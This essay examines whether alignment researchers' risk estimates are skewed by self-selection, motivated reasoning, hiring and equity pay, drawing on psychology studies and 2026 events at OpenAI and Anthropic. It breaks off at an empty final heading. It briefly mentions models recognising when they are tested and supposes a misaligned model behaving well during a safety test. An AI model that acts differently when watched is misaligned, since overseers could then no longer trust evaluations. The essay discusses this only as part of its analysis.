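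Selection by knowledge can therefore explain the same averages as selection by opinion. Suppose half of the population has studied alignment and averages 39%, while the other half has not and averages 2%. The average across everybody, taken in log-odds, is 10%, as before. If people who have studied the problem join the field whatever they concluded, and nobody else does, the field again averages 39%. Someone who saw only the averages for the population and the field couldn't tell this case from the earlier one, in which people joined because they were already worried. Outsiders should ignore the field's 39% if selection is by opinion, because the figure is then an artefact, but they should move most of the way toward it if selection is by knowledge.

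People who have studied alignment seriously but work on something else could settle whether opinion alone or knowledge decides who joins the field. Their estimates should average about 5%, like those of everyone else who stayed out, if opinion alone decides, and close to 39% if knowledge does. Such people are hard to find and to define, partly because people tend to study a danger once they are worried about it and to worry more as they study it.

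### The comparison with philosophers of religion

In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 67% of respondents accepted or leaned toward atheism, while 69.5% of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned toward theism. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that the specialists are the relevant experts because they have studied the arguments about God in the greatest depth, while a leading philosopher of language may never have looked at them closely. Safety researchers could similarly argue that machine learning experts who dismiss their concerns may never have looked closely at the arguments behind them.

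A sceptic will reply that religious people are the ones who choose to study religion. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had specialised in the subject. Respondents could give more than one reason. About 44% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience, and a third mentioned philosophical interest. Only 7%, all of them Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their faith. De Cruz also cautions that theism and the specialism could be correlated for several reasons, and draws a comparison with people who enjoy sport, who are more likely to find the philosophy of sport relevant.

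De Cruz also asked respondents how their beliefs had changed over time. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, often as undergraduates who had met philosophical objections to theism. Thirteen had moved in the other direction. Of the 85 theists in the sample, 11 used to be atheists or agnostics, and of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 used to be believers. If all of these people returned to their earlier views, there would be 86 theists instead of 85. Changes of mind seem to have barely changed the total, so nearly all of the theist majority must come from the beliefs people started with.

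That is good evidence for self-selection, but the sample leaves out philosophers who lost their faith and moved to another subject, and believers whose minds the arguments might have changed if they hadn't given up on the subject early. De Cruz also expects philosophers to understate non-rational influences, since they like to think they follow arguments.

Philosophers as a whole may be a filtered group too. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* suggests that undergraduates see the discipline as hostile to religion, so religious students are less likely to continue. The profession then becomes more secular and seems more hostile to the next generation. The post offers no figures for this, but the logic is sound and also applies to machine learning, where students who find powerful AI frightening may choose not to build it for a living. In both fields, generalists are therefore no more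 neutral a baseline than specialists.

Other specialists also disagree with their colleagues on questions where they are much less likely to have started with a commitment. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of decision theorists would take both boxes, compared with 39% of philosophers generally. Hardly anyone goes into decision theory because they already favor taking both boxes, so their training is the more natural explanation. However, only 48 decision theorists answered, and training can spread a fashionable view as well as a correct one. The post itself calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong".

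Alignment seems to fall between the two cases. As in philosophy of religion, many people arrive with a conviction that drew them to the subject, and no decisive test can correct them. But few safety researchers grew up believing that AI is dangerous. Most presumably came to believe it through arguments they met as students or adults, so the arguments had at least some influence, even if Trammell's filter determined who heard them out.

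Career self-selection could also be stronger in alignment than in philosophy of religion. An atheist can have a good career there, and 18% of De Cruz's respondents were atheists. Someone who is sure that alignment is trivial would find it much harder to justify a career in alignment research. The most important difference is that alignment researchers can run experiments on real AI systems, and the results could change the opinions they arrived with.

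### What people learn after they join

If people agree about how strong a piece of evidence is, it shifts all their estimates by the same amount in log-odds. The recruits in the first example averaged 39% and the population 10%, a gap of 1.76 in log-odds. Evidence about six times as likely if careful alignment would succeed as if it would fail would bring the recruits' average down to the population's original 10%. Evidence ten times as likely would bring it down to 6%. A field that runs experiments for years could find evidence that strong, and if it did, it would be a mistake to dismiss the researchers' view because of what they believed when they joined.

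The good news might not show up in a poll, though. Suppose that researchers whose estimate falls below 20% lose interest and leave, just as people below 20% never joined. After the tenfold evidence, only about one in sixteen would remain, with an average estimate of 30%. A poll would show the field becoming slightly more optimistic, from 39% to 30%, even though the average among everyone who did the research had fallen from 39% to 6%. Attrition on this scale would be hard to miss, but slower attrition could hide a real change of opinion for years. Polling researchers before they start and again later would reveal the change only if the second poll included those who had left.

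Researchers also have to notice evidence against the beliefs they joined with, and the field's institutions may not help them do so. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their work without leaving its "ideological island". Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, says in the article that people who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. Informal publication is fast, but the first people to judge a result have usually passed through the same filters as its author, and an outside reviewer who would have objected to an early step may never see it.

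Working on an unsolved problem every day can also mislead people. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. He knew more about the obstacles than almost anyone, and that knowledge made him too pessimistic about how long they would last. A safety researcher's sense that alignment is decades from a solution could be wrong in the same way, although plenty of engineers have worked for years on problems that really were that far from being solved.

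## How motivated reasoning works inside one person's judgement

A field's estimates can lean one way even if nobody joins or leaves it, because each member can drift toward the answer they would like. Seth Herd, who worked on a US research programme about bias in intelligence analysis before moving to alignment in 2022, describes this drift in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. He argues that the brain mixes the reward for being right with the reward for reaching a conclusion that the person or their friends like. A thought that threatens a valued belief feels slightly unpleasant, so the person turns to something else before consciously considering it.

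Motivated reasoning has a modest effect at any one moment, but Herd thinks the effect becomes large because a complicated judgement passes through several stages, and a bias at one stage affects what reaches the next. Two imaginary researchers, Dana and Evan, illustrate this. Dana is developing a replacement for today's alignment methods, so her work matters most if those methods fail on very capable systems. Evan has spent years refining today's methods and would like them to succeed. Both are honest, and both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that today's methods will fail.

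### Choosing a framing

Before weighing any evidence, Dana and Evan have to decide how to break the question down. Herd compares two published models of AI catastrophe that do this in opposite ways. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith names six things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. He gives each a probability and multiplies them, getting about 5% at first and 10% after a revision. Nate Soares of MIRI instead lists many things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe if somebody soon develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human at most tasks. He thinks each is unlikely and estimates the risk at over 90%.

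Suppose someone has no firm opinions and answers "60%" to every claim. If catastrophe requires six steps, she estimates the risk at 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If survival requires six conditions, she gives survival a 5% chance and so estimates the risk at 95%. To reach a 90% risk in the first case, she would have to be more than 98% sure of every step. People who dislike extreme answers will therefore tend to sound optimistic when asked about steps to catastrophe and pessimistic when asked about conditions for survival.

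Carlsmith and Soares both argued for their numbers at length, so framing can't fully explain the gap. Soares also assumes that somebody develops AGI soon, which raises his figure for reasons unrelated to framing. And the framing may result from the belief, since anyone who already regards catastrophe as the default will naturally ask what could prevent it. Herd can make both models agree with his own estimate, but only by deliberately trying. Otherwise, he says, accepting either framing would push him a long way toward its author's conclusion. He found no experiment similar enough to measure this effect. He also doubts that experienced thinkers are stuck with one framing, and thinks how often they try another matters more.

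Nobody could tell from Dana's choice alone why she prefers the list of conditions for survival. She might prefer it because she came across it first, because it seems the more sensible way to think, or because it makes new methods look necessary.

### Choosing what to read

Psychologists have measured the next stage, choosing what to read, much more thoroughly. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty. They then choose what to read from a list of articles, half of which support their view. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined the results of such studies and found that people preferred information that supported their view by an average of d = 0.36, or a little over a third of a standard deviation.

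A standard approximation turns d into an odds ratio by multiplying it by π/√3 and taking the exponential, which gives 1.92 here. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, which counts 91 studies in the analysis, interprets this as people seeking 1.92 supporting pieces of information for every opposing one. Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the analysis, similarly told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to look at the other side about one time in three.

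Choosing agreeable evidence can distort a belief a great deal. Suppose Dana chooses ten items from a large pool in which half say that today's methods will fail and half say they will work. Each item has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds of the side it supports. If she picks agreeable items at odds of 1.92 to 1, on average she reads about 6.6 on her own side and 3.4 on the other, a net lead of about 3.15 items. If she ignores how she chose them, her odds go from even to 2^3.15, or about 8.9 to 1, and her credence goes from 50% to about 90%. Evan, choosing from the same pool with the opposite preference, ends at about 10%. Both judged every item correctly, and both would have stayed at 50% if they had remembered that the pool was balanced.

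| Odds of picking an agreeable item | Agreeable items out of ten | Credence after ten items | Credence after twenty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 58% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 80% | 94% |
| 1.92 | 6.6 | 90% | 99% |
| 2.5 | 7.1 | 95% | over 99% |

Reading more makes the problem worse until the reader runs out of agreeable material. Experts may well reach that point, since they usually know all the main arguments in their field. Herd suggests that for them this stage is more about choosing which arguments to take seriously and think about at length.

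Results also varied widely around the average. In the individual conditions Hart and colleagues list, d ranges from −1.49, a strong preference for opposing information, to 2.76. The preference for agreeable information was stronger when people held their view with conviction or connected it to their values, and weaker when they were confident in it. It reversed when opposing information was useful for something they had to do. In a 1964 experiment by Canon, confident participants who expected to debate the issue preferred the other side's material (d = −0.55), while unsure participants who expected to write in support of their own view strongly preferred agreeable material (d = 1.14). Alignment researchers tend to have strong convictions about their subject, which should make the bias worse, but those who regularly argue with critics in public have a good reason to read what those critics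 write.

Some studies compared people who had a stake in the answer with people who did not. In four experiments that Brock and Balloun published in 1967, smokers' preference for agreeable information about smoking ranged from 0.74 to 1.21, and non-smokers' from −0.06 to 0.42. But a 1963 study by Feather found almost no preference in either group. Smokers and non-smokers may also have held different beliefs about smoking before they chose what to read, so even a consistent gap would not show that having a stake caused it.

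People may prefer agreeable reading for reasons other than avoiding discomfort. Metzger and colleagues point out that studies of partisan news reading had never measured whether opposing views made readers uncomfortable. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* found that people turned to reassuring information after a suggestion that their health was under threat, and that this might even override the wish to defend their own opinion. The paper describes this conclusion as tentative. If it holds for AI, frightened pessimists may sometimes seek out good news that contradicts their views, the opposite of what confirmation bias would predict.

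Researchers choose which tests to run as well as what to read. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards and test a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. They should turn over the vowel and the even number, because only those cards could break the rule. Herd cites a meta-analysis of 228 experiments in which only about a quarter of participants chose the card corresponding to the even number.

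Dawson and colleagues (2002) gave participants a reason to want the rule to be false by untruthfully telling them something that implied they might die early or that a negative stereotype applied to them. Participants could then test what they had been told. According to Herd, about 50% looked for disconfirming evidence properly, compared with about 15% of those without such a reason. Many people who fail the task can therefore do it when they dislike the conclusion. An alignment researcher might likewise test a rival's method more severely than her own without noticing.

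### Weighing and remembering the evidence

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied how people judge the arguments they are given. In two experiments, 262 students on introductory politics courses gave their opinions on gun control and affirmative action, then rated four arguments on each side of one of these issues. The experimenters asked the students to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. The students still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. The bias was largest among those who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue, and mostly small or absent among the rest.

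A computer secretly timed the students. On average, they spent only a second or two longer on unwelcome arguments, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). But the knowledgeable and committed students spent 25 to 50% longer on them. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to list their thoughts. The students listed more thoughts about the unwelcome arguments, and nearly all of these were attacks. Herd reports more than six attacks per unwelcome argument, which is hard to reconcile with the original paper's average of 2.5 comments of all kinds per argument.

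The students could also choose arguments by their source, such as the National Rifle Association. Knowledgeable students picked like-minded sources 70 to 75% of the time, a stronger preference than the average in Hart's analysis. After rating a balanced set of arguments, the most knowledgeable students' views on affirmative action became 27% more extreme on average. Students who had rated the arguments more evenly showed no significant change.

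Taber and Lodge think that knowledge gives people more ways to counter unwelcome arguments. If that applies to alignment, the best-informed optimists and pessimists could be the hardest to persuade. But skill at reasoning may work differently. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after they saw new evidence with the beliefs an unbiased reasoner would have reached. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased answer. Herd reads the research as showing that expertise and intelligence usually neither reduce nor increase bias.

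Scientists also scrutinise unwelcome results more closely, as Taber and Lodge note in their introduction. Suppose Dana runs twenty experiments, of which ten suggest that today's methods will fail and ten that they will work. Two results on each side came from bugs in the code. The ten favourable results surprise her, so she checks them, finds the two caused by bugs and discards them. She doesn't check the other ten. She now has ten results against eight. If she started at 50% and each result has a likelihood ratio of 2, her odds that today's methods will fail are now 4 to 1, or 80%. Had she checked everything, she would have had eight results on each side and stayed at 50%. A colleague who reviewed only the discarded experiments would find nothing wrong, because she was right to discard both.

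Celniker and Ditto (2024) found a related bias in how people judge others' research. Herd reports that participants who saw results that conflicted with their politics and beliefs rated the study's methods much lower than participants who had not seen the results. Some of that may be reasonable, since a result that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence is more likely to come from a faulty study. But Celniker and Ditto also measured what participants believed beforehand, and found that what participants *wanted* to be true had a separate effect.

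Herd estimates from the political studies that people typically rate agreeable evidence 8 to 16% higher than disagreeable evidence. Memory seems to add less bias. Results in the studies Herd looked at range from about 10% better recall of agreeable arguments to no difference or even the reverse. The meta-analysis in *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* also found the effect only inconsistently. Its explanation is that people often examine opposing information carefully to resist it, and so remember it fairly well.

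People who remember opposing arguments well may still be misled. Herd suspects that they remember the most irritating arguments rather than the best ones. Evan might recall a dozen claims that today's methods will fail and be sure he has been fair to the other side, even though most of them are among the silliest.

### Deciding whom to trust

Dana can't check every argument herself, so she also has to decide whose judgement to rely on. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models mathematically how a wish about one question can affect beliefs about another. A voter who wants a politician to be doing well can believe it more easily if he also believes that the critical newspapers are unreliable. In the same way, Dana can protect her conclusion by lowering her opinion of the researchers who dispute it, though to her this will feel like noticing that they are careless.

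Estimates of how much a source's credibility affects how people judge evidence vary widely. Herd cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which credibility explained 6.5% of the variation in people's evaluations and expertise explained about 3%. In a 1993 meta-analysis of mostly different studies, the figures were 4.5% for all kinds of credibility and 16% for expertise. None of these studies involved researchers judging respected colleagues, whose influence may be much greater.

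People also tend to count the same opinion more than once. If a colleague's verdict that today's methods will fail has a likelihood ratio of 4, it should move Dana from 50% to 80%. If she also hears it from three people who are only repeating him, and treats all four verdicts as independent, her odds become 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure. This mistake doesn't require a motive, but a motive can make it worse if Dana asks where an opinion came from only when she dislikes it. Herd thinks this kind of double counting is a severe problem in the alignment field, although he didn't try to estimate its size.

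### How the biases add up

Herd estimates the total effect by giving each stage a factor by which it inflates the odds of the belief a person already favours, then multiplying the factors together. He counts every stage twice, because the people someone trusts are biased too. The table shows his figures for an average scientist, who looks at all the evidence but is attached to a framing, and for a typical participant in a psychology study.

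| Stage | Average scientist | Typical participant | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Choosing evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 | Hart's analysis, reduced for the scientist |
| Weighing evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Experiments, mostly on politics |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Experiments with mixed results |
| Trusted people's framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | Guess |
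| Trusted people's choice of evidence | 1.1 | 2 | Guess |
| Trusted people's weighing | 1.12 | 1.12 | Rough reading of studies on credibility |
| Trusted people's memory | 1.1 | 1.1 | Guess |
| All stages multiplied | 2.86 | 9.01 | |
| After allowing for biases that don't all point the same way | 2.30 | 6.60 | Guess |
| What an accurate 50% becomes | 69% | 86% | |

The 50% rises to 58% with smaller factors for someone who works very hard to avoid bias, and to 97% with larger factors for someone in an echo chamber who makes no such effort.

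Half of the eight factors are guesses, and so is the allowance for biases that point in different directions. Experiments have measured three of the biases within one person, in choosing, weighing and remembering evidence. If a typical participant had only those three, the same method would turn 50% into about 66% instead of 86%. The measured factors come from studies of students and paid volunteers doing short tasks, and Herd calls the numbers little better than order-of-magnitude estimates. He invites readers to substitute their own, but maintains that the biases compound.

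Another weakness of the method is that it treats a preference for agreeable reading as if it were a factor that multiplies the odds of a belief. When Dana chose ten items at odds of 1.92 to 1, the odds of her belief rose by a factor of 8.9. If each item had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, they would have risen by a factor of about 1.35. Herd's 1.9 is therefore too low for someone who selectively reads a lot of strong evidence and too high for someone who reads a little weak evidence. Likewise, the effect of rating agreeable evidence 12% higher depends on how many items a person rates.

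The compounding argument applies equally to Dana and Evan, so an onlooker can't use it to judge which of them is closer to the truth. It is a reason to expect both to be too confident.

### When different starting beliefs look like motive

All of this assumes that psychologists can recognise motivated reasoning. The strongest objection is the political scientist Andrew Little's 2025 proof that a motivated person can hold exactly the same opinions as an unbiased person who started with different beliefs. An earlier version, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021), states that the two would still agree after seeing any evidence.

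Motivated reasoning can have the same effect on a person's conclusions as more optimistic starting odds. Suppose Evan's starting odds that today's methods will work are even, but his wish for them to work triples whatever odds he arrives at. Fay has no such wish and starts at 3 to 1. They both read evidence that is four times as likely if the methods will fail as if they will work. Evan's odds become 1 × ¼ × 3 and Fay's become 3 × ¼, so both end at 3 to 4, or about 43%. They would agree after any other evidence too, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. Asking Evan for his odds beforehand wouldn't distinguish him from Fay either, since his wish would already have tripled his answer to 3 to 1.

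Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still reach different conclusions, because they hold different beliefs about how models behave. This undermines one of the most common accusations in the alignment debate, that the other side is refusing to face the evidence. Suppose a new model passes a safety test. Evan thinks an aligned model would pass 95% of the time and a misaligned one 30% of the time, so the result has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favour of alignment. Dana agrees about the aligned model, but she suspects that a capable misaligned model would recognise the test and behave well. She thinks it would pass 90% of the time, which gives a ratio of only about 1.06.

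Taber and Lodge's results can be read the same way. They concede that people may reasonably give a lot of weight to opinions they have thought about carefully, and that "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article. Herd accepts Little's result but doubts that such reasoning should be called fully rational. Two equally intelligent people could disagree because of which arguments and friends they happened to encounter first.

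Little's result shows that a common kind of evidence, differences in how people with different opinions respond to the same information, can't detect the effect of motives. Motives may still have an effect, and other kinds of evidence can avoid this problem. The most direct comes from experiments that assign motives at random, such as the "team France" experiment by Hubeny and colleagues, because the groups then have the same starting beliefs on average. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola says scholars now mostly agree that a test of motivated reasoning must manipulate motives, but argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly.

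| Study | Source of the motive | Does it isolate motive from prior belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Hart and colleagues | Mostly opinions and habits that people already had | Mostly not |
| Taber and Lodge | Political opinions that people already had | No |
| Dawson and colleagues | An unpleasant false claim about the participant | Partly, since people may also find the claim implausible |
| Celniker and Ditto | Preferences that people already had, with prior beliefs measured separately | Partly, since the measurements may be imprecise |
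| Hubeny and colleagues | A team assigned at random | Yes, but the motive was weak and the effect small |

Another test varies the order in which people learn things. An unbiased person who sees the same two pieces of information should reach the same conclusion whichever comes first. But if one piece creates a motive, it can distort only how the person interprets what they read afterwards. Little and Nunnari (2025) used this idea in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* They randomly varied the partisanship of real endorsements of ballot proposals and when participants learned about those endorsements. A version for AI could tell some safety researchers which company had produced a result before they judged it, and tell others afterwards.

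New questions can also help identify motive. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* argues that if people have no real prior beliefs about an issue, systematic differences in how political groups assess the evidence point to motive. This test would be hard to run on alignment difficulty, because most researchers already have an opinion that bears on any new question about it.

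Asking people before and after they take a job would also help. If Evan's odds suddenly tripled when he took his job, Fay's fixed starting belief couldn't reproduce that change. But Evan may also have learned things in the job, so any comparison group would need to have learned the same things.

It may not matter much to a listener whether Evan or Fay is speaking. If Evan's optimism comes from a wish, the listener should ignore the threefold increase. If Fay's comes from her starting belief, he should ask what supports that belief, and ignore it too unless she has evidence he lacks. In both cases, he learns more from how far new evidence moved them than from where they ended up. The difference matters more to someone trying to correct the error, because a person with a different starting belief needs evidence, while a motivated person may also need a less painful way to change their mind.

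### Why slow feedback leaves room for bias

Feedback often corrects motivated reasoning. A chess player who overrates her attacks because she enjoys attacking will lose games until she stops. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper that Herd summarises, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people should trust an expert's intuition only if the subject has stable regularities, the expert has had enough practice at recognising them, and feedback is quick and clear. Chess, firefighting and some areas of medicine meet these conditions, but stock-picking, clinical psychology and long-range political forecasting do not. In many subjects with poor feedback, very simple statistical formulas predict better than experts do.

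Herd adds broad questions about alignment to the second list. The systems in question don't exist yet, so Dana and Evan could be wrong for twenty years, or even their whole careers, without finding out. If the brain learns from a mixture of being right and feeling good, as Herd argues, then almost all the feedback they get on this question comes from feeling good, such as when colleagues immediately approve of a conclusion.

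Superforecasters have no settled cases to learn from here either, and Herd doubts that a skill they practised mostly on shorter-term events carries over.

Some parts of alignment research provide quick feedback. If Evan predicts that a training method will stop a model from lying on a particular test, he can find out within days. Herd thinks researchers are often justified in being confident about narrow questions they have worked on for a long time. That confidence becomes a problem when they extend it to the broad question of how hard alignment is, which depends on many narrow questions, including some outside their expertise. Evan might have an excellent record of predicting his own experiments but no practice at judging whether their results will hold for much more capable systems.

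## Hiring, departures, pay and colleagues at AI companies

Someone who joins an AI company gets a salary, new colleagues and usually some shares, and any of these could change how hard they think alignment is. The company's average opinion can also be skewed by who joins and who leaves, even if nobody changes their mind. Public arguments focus mostly on pay, but hiring may influence the average opinion just as much, even if everyone is honest.

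### Who takes the job

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical AI company with two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. With option B, the company is certain to lose 20% of its market share. A firm that cared only about money would treat the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy. It would choose option A because it would prefer a 10% chance of losing everything to the certain loss of a fifth of its market.

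The staff would presumably prefer option B if they knew the true risk. But they have only estimates, which vary randomly, and the company hires people whose estimates are low enough to make option A look acceptable. Everyone who works there then sincerely but mistakenly supports option A.

The post doesn't specify how much the estimates vary. If they centre on the true 10% and vary as widely as in the main example of how people join the safety field, about 31% of candidates put the risk below 5%, and their estimates average about 2%. A company that hired only from this group would have staff who, on average, underestimate the risk by a factor of five, even though the full pool of candidates had no bias. Interviewers wouldn't need to ask about risk for this to happen. A commenter on the post suggests that the filter could work through something vaguer, such as "culture fit", but warns that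 anyone who fails to find the effect could always claim that the real mechanism is more indirect.

In one reply, leogao, a commenter who works at OpenAI, calls selective hiring "very real" but says candidates do much of the filtering themselves. According to him, many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, while others join, find the work stressful and leave. He guesses that the vast majority of his colleagues don't see extinction from AGI as a serious possibility, and that most may not really take AGI seriously either.

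He is more doubtful about two other mechanisms in the post. The first is that a company could keep its staff from recognising a danger by splitting the relevant facts among teams that rarely talk. leogao agrees that teams in a large company rarely talk, but says this happens by default, and he doubts that sharing the facts would make many more people worry about extinction. The second is that a company could fire dissenters. He knows of only one person whom OpenAI arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and he calls the circumstances complicated. He says most of the worried people who left did so because they felt unhappy or sidelined.

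A commenter found it strange that people who share an office and see the same evidence could disagree so much about extinction, and wondered whether discussing it was taboo. leogao thought a taboo wasn't needed to explain this, because for most people a job is just a job, and few employees anywhere have strong beliefs about where their company's technology is heading. Another commenter objected that OpenAI hadn't always been like this, and that if worried people stopped applying and those already there felt sidelined, the company had in effect filtered them out, intentionally or not.

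leogao also describes how OpenAI rewards some kinds of alignment work more than others. A project gets a large boost if it will improve a model's capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. This could make company researchers too optimistic by a different route. They would collect a lot of evidence about the parts of alignment that today's products need, where progress may be fastest, and much less about controlling systems more capable than people.

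Hiring affects different companies differently. The researcher Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports his view that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood it well but felt locked in a race.

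If worried researchers tend to choose Anthropic, the two companies' staff will disagree even though both groups own shares in an AI company. That disagreement would be hard to explain by pay alone. However, the comparison comes from one man who had spent only four months at Anthropic.

### Who leaves

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a large model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He announced on X that he was leaving the industry because neither of his employers was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move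 faster if they stopped.

According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he resigned two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, which employees get after six months. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by inflating Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments adopted the temporary ban on capability improvements that he has suggested. He therefore seems to have been speaking against his financial interest twice over, and listeners should give that kind of testimony more weight.

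But Coxon's testimony is only partly about alignment difficulty. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, and that he feared it would have to cut corners later. Someone who thought alignment was moderately hard could resign for that reason. His concern that models now recognise when someone is testing them is more relevant to how hard alignment is, because researchers may not be able to trust their tests.

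Several people had already left OpenAI and other companies over the risks. RMF24, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes Coxon as one of the first to leave Anthropic for this reason. Mills adds that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably already had their shares. When employees receive their shares over time, those who are worried have a reason to postpone leaving, so the number who resign in a given month is a poor measure of how many are worried.

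A handful of resignations can't show what a whole company believes. If 30% of a staff of 5,000 think alignment is close to hopeless and 1% of that group resign in protest each year, fifteen people leave. Fifteen also leave if only 3% hold that view but 10% of them resign. An outsider who only counted resignations couldn't tell these cases apart. Protest resignations also attract far more attention than ordinary ones. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and a researcher who quit because her employer was too cautious would probably get less attention.

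Some people who share Coxon's view have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on supervising systems that are hard for humans to check, also supported Coxon, writing in a personal capacity.

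Anthropic is therefore unlike the imaginary company described earlier, where every pessimist resigns, and its few resignations are only weak evidence that the remaining staff are optimists. Departures may have had more effect at OpenAI, where leogao thinks worried people often leave because of stress.

### What staff stand to gain

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion shares in other forms. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, these holdings were worth more than $270 billion.

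*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a total of $232 billion for about 5,300 employees at the estimated $83 price, or about $44 million each. Newspapers have sometimes presented averages like this as what every employee owns, as in the Hindustan Times headline *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026). Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that the distribution was very uneven, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

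| Value of holding | Employees above it, by Hill's estimate | Share of 5,300 employees |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | about 5,100 | 96% |
| $10 million | up to 2,800 | up to 53% |
| $100 million | about 600 | 11% |

If Hill is right, the median employee owns roughly $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The research firm Sacra estimated more cautiously that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in vested shares. Both firms used models. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) points out that the company's filing doesn't disclose individual holdings.

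Most of this money still depends on the share price. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the company's annual results, so they must keep at least 55% for longer. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million on paper if the price fell by 10%.

An ordinary engineer has little effect on the share price, so owning shares gives her little reason to act differently. It may still give her a reason to hope that certain conclusions are true, which is enough for motivated reasoning. The financial incentive is more direct for an evaluator who can delay a product. If her verdict reduced the share price by 1%, colleagues she could identify would together lose more than $2 billion.

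Shares become more valuable when the company does well, which can happen even if alignment is hard. A shareholder can believe that alignment is very hard and still expect to become rich, as long as she also believes her company should continue. Pay may therefore distort beliefs about whether to keep building AI more than it distorts beliefs about how hard alignment is. Hubinger's position is at least compatible with this, since he sees no plan for aligning superintelligence and works for a company that is trying to build it.

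Another commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* explains how responsible people can work at irresponsible companies. Employees at AI companies often think that if their own company went bankrupt, its influence would pass to somebody less responsible. The commenter doesn't know how often they are wrong, but finds it worrying that people at so many different companies believe this. If a bankrupt company's influence went equally to its rivals, the belief would be true only at companies more responsible than their average rival. Widespread agreement with it would be better evidence of bias than a low estimate of how hard alignment is, because some of the people who hold it must be wrong.

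leogao doubts that money matters much to the most senior people at OpenAI. He thinks that many of them want to achieve something great in machine learning or to be part of something important, and that very able people who care mainly about money quit after a few years to retire or start their own companies. If so, a large payout might reduce bias in those who stay by making them financially independent. It might also leave the company with the people most attached to building AI, whose motive to think it safe would survive the sale of every share they own.

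Differences in when employees joined Anthropic could help test whether money shapes belief. Options that Anthropic granted up to 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and Hill's chief executive told Reuters that early employees in very junior roles should do better than senior people who joined shortly before the listing. Two people who now do the same job may therefore differ greatly in wealth for reasons mostly unrelated to their opinions. If money does shape belief, the richer one should be more confident that Anthropic ought to continue. But early employees may have joined because they trusted the founders, so researchers would also need to know what both people thought when they arrived.

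### How much a stake can change a judgement

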